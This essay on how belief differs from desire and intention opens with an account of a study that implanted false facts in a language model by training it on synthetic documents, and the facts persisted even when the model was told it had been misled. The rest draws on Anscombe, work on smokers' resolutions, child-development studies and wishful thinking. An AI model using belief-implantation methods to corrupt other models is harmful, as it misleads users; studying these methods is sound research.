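In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose internal settings researchers can alter. The false facts ranged from the plausible, such as a report that a well-known golfer had turned down a move to a rival league, to the absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F.

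Slocum and colleagues compared three methods: stating the false fact in the model's instructions, editing the parts of the network that store a particular fact, and training the model on 40,000 computer-written documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

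Slocum and colleagues then gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as writing the code for a smart oven or making a web page with a cake recipe. A second language model judged whether the results fitted the false fact or the true one. Instructions and document training led the model to act on most of the false facts, though not on the absurd ones. Direct editing mostly failed. To check that the model hadn't just learned to write "450" near the word "cake", they also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and about how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last. Instructions and document training affected these answers too.

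So far, a model that had read the false fact in its instructions looked much like one that had learned it from documents. A difference appeared when Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked what they actually believed. Models with the instructions often abandoned the claim, but those trained on documents usually kept it, and also defended it against another model over several rounds of argument.

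The models given instructions behaved rather like a person who assumes something for the sake of a task. Velleman's claim that assuming and believing can lead to the same behaviour seems to hold for the oven code, where a different kind of test was needed to tell them apart. Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. In that activity, the facts learned from documents often looked like genuine knowledge, except when they contradicted basic facts about the world.

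The absurd facts produced mixed behaviour. One model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Two observers who each saw only one of these tasks would disagree about whether the model believed the law. It may be better to say that the model relies on the law only in some tasks than to insist that one observer is right.

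In all these tasks, the user's request supplied the goal. A fuller test would change the goal as well. Suppose a user wants a cake to come out slightly underbaked in the usual time, and asks the model that learned about cakes from documents what oven temperature to use. If the model combines a belief about baking with the user's goal, it should choose a temperature below 450 °F, perhaps 425 °F, even though that would burn a real cake. If it has only learned to write 450 for cakes, it will write 450 again.

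## Telling what people expect from what they want

Alice runs a choir, and Bob has a key to the hall where it rehearses. She messages him, "The side door will be open by seven." She may be predicting that the caretaker will have opened it, or she may be asking Bob to unlock it. If Bob mistakes a request for a prediction, the singers will be locked out, while the opposite mistake will make him leave home early to unlock a door that is already open.

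Demski used a case of this form against Worley. Bob has to decide whether to rely on the door being open or make sure that it is, and he can't tell from the message which to do. Suppose leaving early would be a loss of 1 to him, a locked door would be a loss of 10, and he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Alice is asking him to open it. Staying at home has an expected loss of 3, so he would do better to leave early and lose 1. But if he writes back to ask what she meant, he will have to leave early only if it was a request, which gives an expected loss of 0.3. Asking therefore reduces his expected loss by 0.7.

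### Clues in what Alice says and does

Grammar often shows whether a speaker expects something or wants it. "Please open the side door" is a request, and "I hope the side door is open" expresses a wish. But people also give orders in sentences that look like forecasts. In *Intention*, Anscombe imagined a doctor who tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The doctor is both telling the patient what will happen and ordering the nurse to do it.

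Bob could learn more by finding out what would make Alice take the message back:

| What Alice learns | If she was forecasting | If she was asking |
|---|---|---|
| The caretaker is ill | She withdraws the message | She lets it stand |
| The rehearsal is off | She lets it stand | She withdraws the message |

The caretaker's illness matters to a forecast because it is evidence about whether the door will be open, while the cancelled rehearsal matters to a request because it removes her reason for wanting the door open. Psychologists use the same logic when they change what a rat believes about a lever or how much it wants the food.

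Alice's preparations are a less direct clue. If she packs her own key, she isn't counting on the door being open. She may doubt that the caretaker will come or that Bob will do as she asked. If she leaves her key at home, she may trust either of them. So her preparations show how confident she is, but not whether her confidence depends on Bob.

Bob could also offer her a bet that the door will be open at seven *even if he stays at home*. She should accept if she was forecasting what the caretaker would do, and refuse if she was asking Bob for help. Without the condition that Bob stays at home, she might accept either way. As with the homeowner's bet on a flood, her answer could mislead him if money would matter more to her when the door was locked.

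### Two uses of "I will"

Sentences about the speaker's own future are harder to sort. "I am going to fail this exam" is usually a prediction, but a student who wants to be thrown out of law school could use the same words to announce a plan. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses this sentence to show that the distinction between predicting an action and expressing an intention is intuitively clear, and explains that grammar can't account for it because the same sentence can express either.

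Anscombe looked instead at how the speaker would justify what she said. If we ask the student why she is going to fail, she may give evidence, such as that she hasn't opened the textbook, or a reason to fail, such as that her father will then let her study music. According to *Intention* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement about one's own future expresses an intention if the question "Why?", understood as asking for a reason to act, applies to it. Some statements pass this test and are also predictions. A man who says he will have the soup may give both a reason, that he likes it, and evidence, that he always has it.

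Anscombe also noticed that someone can intend one thing and expect the opposite. A man hanging from a precipice by his fingers may be certain that he will have to let go and still be determined not to. He could say "I am not going to let go" to express his intention and "I am going to let go" to express his belief. The two statements would sound contradictory, but we would understand him.

### The smoker who resolves to quit

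Most people who make difficult resolutions are in a milder version of this position. The main example in *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) is a smoker who decides to quit. He throws away his cigarettes, tells his family he won't smoke any more, and moves a dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But he has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times before they succeed, often as many as eight to ten, and he has no reason to think he is different. Should he believe he will succeed?

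Suppose a smoker decides to quit. If he believes he will succeed, he seems to be ignoring evidence that would lead his doctor to doubt it. If he doesn't believe it, Marušić argues, his decision isn't serious. A decision is supposed to settle what he will do, and that isn't settled if he thinks he will probably smoke again.

Marušić considers several ways out. The smoker could decide only to *try*. But if trying means refusing a cigarette when he badly wants one, he will probably fail at that too, and if it means less than that, he has hardly decided anything. He could be only moderately confident that he will succeed, but someone who is only 66 per cent sure that a friend's train will be on time can't sincerely say that it will be, and Marušić thinks a sincere promise requires at least as much confidence as a sincere statement. The smoker could also not decide at all, but by that standard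 people shouldn't marry or set out to learn Chinese.

Or he could plan as if he will succeed, without believing that he will. Marušić compares this to laying a place at dinner for a friend, Caitlin, who probably can't come. The host can sensibly lay the place, but he can't promise his son, who adores her, that she will be there.

Marušić argues that the smoker should believe he will quit, provided it is rational to decide to quit. Quitting is up to him, in the sense that he will fail only if he stops trying. Marušić argues that when something is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by considering the reasons for doing it, not by predicting our behavior. The doctor can't decide for the smoker, so she should go by the statistics. In *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, Ziska (2015) also argues that the beliefs we form by deciding what to do aren't based on evidence about what we will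 do. His argument doesn't require that the benefits of a belief can be reasons to hold it.

Rioux, in *Hope*, argues instead that a serious decision requires hope, not belief that one will succeed. In her example, Betsy has a poor record with exercise but decides to run a marathon. Betsy thinks her chances are low, yet she tries different running plans, finds a running partner and hires an expensive coach. If asked, she says she isn't confident she will manage it but doesn't believe she will fail either. It would be odd to call her decision half-hearted. Hope, as Rioux describes it, includes a desire for the outcome, a belief that it is possible but not certain, and a habit of attending to that possibility. This attention helps Betsy find new methods where a person who dwelt on past failures might give up. *Why Cognitivism?* finds none of the standard arguments that intending to do something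 involves believing one will do it compelling.

Marušić's best argument is about planning. He says that someone who expects to fail should hedge, so acting as if he will succeed would be irrational. But some of the smoker's actions, such as throwing away his cigarettes and sitting in the non-smoking section, make success more likely, and they can be worthwhile even if his chance is only one in ten. Buying insurance at the non-smoker's rate, by contrast, saves him money only if he quits. Suppose it saves him 200 but carries a penalty of 1,000 if he smokes again. With a 0.9 chance of relapse, he should expect to lose 700 by buying it. He can be entirely serious about quitting and still pay the smoker's rate for a year.

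Rioux also reports Marušić's argument that a person who has decided to do something but thinks he probably won't could lose money whatever happens. For example, the smoker might pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if he quits, because he has decided to quit, and 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if he doesn't, because the statistics make that likely. He would then spend 1.8 to collect 1. But he can avoid this loss by basing both bets on the statistics, since deciding to quit doesn't oblige him to bet on it.

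The two sides are closer than they seem. Rioux says that Marušić and those who share his view let the smoker use his record when deciding whether and how to quit. They object only to his using it, once he has decided, to judge whether he will follow through. On that point Rioux seems right. The smoker can truthfully say that he has decided to quit, that he hopes to succeed and that most people don't. If he tells Bob that he won't smoke any more, Bob learns what he intends. Bob should also look at the statistics before renting him a flat with white carpets, though Marušić thinks that someone who trusts the smoker may believe him.

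### When children learn the difference

To understand Alice's message, Bob has to know that her wishes may differ from his own. *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) tested whether very young children know this. Each child was given a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods, looking delighted with one and disgusted by the other. She acted as if she liked the crackers with half the children and the broccoli with the other half. Then she held out her hand halfway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

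| Age | Children tested | Children who offered food | Correct when she liked crackers | Correct when she liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 81 | 26 | 72% | 13% |
| 18 months | 78 | 55 | 76% | 69% |

The younger children mostly offered crackers, regardless of which food the experimenter liked. The older ones usually offered what she had enjoyed, even when they didn't like it themselves. Six of the older children held out food and then snatched it back, but only when the food was crackers and she wanted crackers. Repacholi and Gopnik thought these children knew what she wanted but couldn't bear to give it up.

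The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only eight of the 14-month-olds in the broccoli group offered anything, and seven of them offered crackers. Twenty-six 18-month-olds in that group responded. The younger 14 of these were right half the time, no better than guessing, while 11 of the older 12 were right. The main evidence that children of this age can set aside their own tastes therefore comes from those 12 older children.

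The successful children may just have remembered which food had made the experimenter smile and wanted to see her smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger children could have done the same but didn't, and that the children seemed to find her disgust more entertaining than her pleasure. Doan and Denison (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, found that experience can help infants develop the ability earlier. Infants under 18 months who had watched two adults like different objects later gave an experimenter the food she liked, while those who had watched two adults like the same objects gave her the food they themselves liked.

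The broccoli study concerns whose desire it is, and doesn't test whether a child can tell desires from beliefs. In *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs*, Wellman and Woolley (1990) studied this with stories. In one, Sam wants to find his rabbit and take it to school, but he looks in the garden and finds a dog. The children were asked whether he would keep looking or go to school. Of 16 two-year-olds, 13 answered at least five of six such questions correctly. They didn't need to think about Sam's beliefs, because a child who knows what Sam wants and where it is can predict that he will go there. Her prediction will be wrong, though, whenever Sam is mistaken about where it is.

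Wellman and Woolley then asked 20 children, averaging three years old, matched questions about desires and beliefs. In the desire stories, a character wanted the opposite of what the child would choose, such as to play with puzzles rather than sand. In the belief stories, the character thought a lost puppy was in the place the child hadn't guessed. The children were right 93 per cent of the time about desires and 73 per cent of the time about beliefs. Seventeen answered all three desire questions correctly, but only nine did so for beliefs. Nine children passed the desire questions and failed the belief questions, while only one did the reverse.

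One objection is that "think" may be a harder word than "want". Wellman and Woolley answer that children of this age already say "think", and that their trouble with the word may come from not yet having the idea it expresses. Their answer doesn't rule out the objection, since children can say a word long before they understand it.

Tests that use few words give a different picture. Buttelmann (2014) showed 18-month-olds a box for toy blocks that now had a spoon in it. When an experimenter reached for the box, what the infants gave her depended on whether she knew about the spoon. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) gives the example of someone who throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it, which is cruel if they knew about the lunch and an honest mistake if they thought the bag was empty. In Woo's experiments, 15-month-olds watched two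 characters open boxes for a third who wanted a particular toy. If the toys had changed places without the helpers seeing, the infants preferred the helper who opened the box where the wanted toy used to be.

If these results hold up, infants can combine a belief with a goal well before they can answer Wellman and Woolley's questions correctly. But findings about infants have a mixed record of replication. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) repeated three tests of whether young children track what others know or believe. They fully reproduced one result, that two-year-olds are sensitive to another person's ignorance. In a second test, 18-month-olds behaved much as in the original study, but the researchers ran only one of the two conditions needed to show that the infants were tracking mental states.

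Evidence about early understanding of goals is also uncertain. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) describe two bodies of research that suggest conflicting accounts of when children understand helping and desire. Part of the case for early understanding came from studies in which infants preferred a character that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2024 Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported an attempt to replicate this finding in 37 laboratories. Of the infants who saw these scenes, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what we would expect by chance.

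The order in which children learn to talk about desires and beliefs is better established than the age at which they first understand either. The order gives Demski some support, because children who had a single concept for both should find questions about wanting and questions about believing equally hard. But it is evidence about how children think about these states, and doesn't show that the states themselves work differently in the brain.

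### Wishful thinking

Adults who know the difference may still let what they want affect what they expect. Examples are easy to find, such as voters who expect their own candidate to win, but they are hard to interpret. If a voter's friends mostly agree with her, she has some evidence, though from a biased sample, that her candidate is popular. She may also have come to like him because he looked likely to win. To find out whether desires change expectations, researchers have to change what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

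In the classic experiment, the experimenter tells people what proportion of the cards in a pack are marked and asks them to predict whether the next card will be marked. Some people win money if it is, and others lose. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed such studies in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). People predicted a marked card more often when they stood to gain from one, but when researchers asked how *likely* a marked card was, the effect was not reliable. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu had found so little sign of the effect in their own experiments that they called their 1995 paper *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*.

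Windschitl and colleagues later proposed that people in the card experiments mostly judge the odds realistically but guess in the direction they would like. If half the cards are marked, either guess will be right half the time, so a hopeful guess is no less accurate. If 70 per cent are marked, a person who guesses "unmarked" out of hope lowers her chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.3. On this account, a yes-or-no prediction about an even chance may reflect what someone wants more than what she expects. If so, Bob should ask Alice how likely the door is to be open, and not just whether it will be.

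Fear may bias people's judgments more than hope does. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people, who had to identify patterns on a screen. Some patterns meant they might get an electric shock or lose money. People were less likely to identify these patterns correctly, and the bias was greater when the patterns were harder to make out. Paying people more for correct answers reduced the bias only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. When the patterns meant possible gains instead of losses, the bias disappeared.

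These experiments leave more room for self-deception than the card studies. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked can hardly deceive herself about the odds, but someone looking at a blurry pattern has to interpret it. Alice's evidence about the caretaker may be more like the pattern. If he said on Monday that he would "try to get there", she could take this as a promise or as a warning.

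### What is normal

The way people use the word "normal" also supports Worley's theory. In *Normality*, Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe (2017) compared what people thought were the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Both the average and the ideal affected what people called normal, so the normal amount of television tended to be less than the average but more than the ideal.

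Bear and Knobe found the same mixture when people judged whether an amount was large or small and how good an example something was of its kind. In their last experiment, they taught people about a new category, telling them separately what was common and what was desirable. People combined the two into one idea of what was normal.

This looks like a case of people failing to separate how things are from how they should be, but they merged the two for only one purpose. When Bear and Knobe asked about the average and the ideal separately, people gave different answers, which counts against the stronger claim that they have a single idea of both.

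Merging them is often sensible because, as Demski said, people tend to keep practices that work. Suppose half the possible ways of cooking rice are good, and that good ones become common 60 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent. A visitor who sees that a method is common can then be 75 per cent sure that it is good. Conversely, if she learns only that a method is good, her estimate that it is common should rise from 40 to 60 per cent.

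Parents use sentences that look like descriptions to teach children how to behave. When a father tells his son "We don't hit people" just after the boy has hit his sister, the boy learns a rule, although in most families the sentence is also roughly true as a description.

The connection does not hold when something spreads for reasons other than being good. Many drivers look at their phones, but a new driver would be wrong to conclude that this is safe. A planner who asks residents the normal speed of cars passing a school would also be misled if they give a figure somewhere between how fast drivers go and how fast they ought to go. The planner needs the actual speed to decide where to put a crossing, and needs to know the safe speed as well to decide what the limit should be.

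### Relying on a wishful speaker

Suppose Bob now knows that Alice was making a forecast, but suspects her of wishful thinking. Without her message, he would think the door equally likely to be open or locked. A careful forecaster might say "open" on 95 per cent of the days when it will be open and 5 per cent of the days when it won't. If Alice is that careful, Bob can be 95 per cent sure that the door will be open when she says "open". He should then stay at home, since his expected loss from a locked door is 0.5, compared with a loss of 1 from leaving early.

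A wishful Alice might say "open" whenever the door will be open and also on 60 per cent of the days when it won't. Her message should then raise Bob's credence that it will be open only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. The expected cost of staying at home is 3.75, so he should leave early, as he would have done without hearing from her. If he treats her as a careful forecaster, he will lose an average of 2.75 each time he relies on her good news. Her bad news is completely reliable, because she says that the door will be locked only when it will be.

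Her optimism does no harm when nothing depends on it, and little harm if Bob knows to allow for it. It is more dangerous to a new choir member. It can also hurt Alice, because a person who can't bear to think about a locked door won't arrange for a spare key. If Engelmann and colleagues are right, she is most likely to make this mistake when the evidence is unclear and the possible outcome is unpleasant, which is when a spare key would be most useful.

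Bob could ask what she plans to do if the door is locked. If she has no plan, he still won't know whether she has good reason to be confident or has avoided thinking about it. He can find out by asking how she knows it will be open. If she says "The caretaker rang me an hour ago", he has reason to rely on it. But "It has to be open, we've got twenty people coming" only explains why she wants the door to be open, so he has reason to bring his key.
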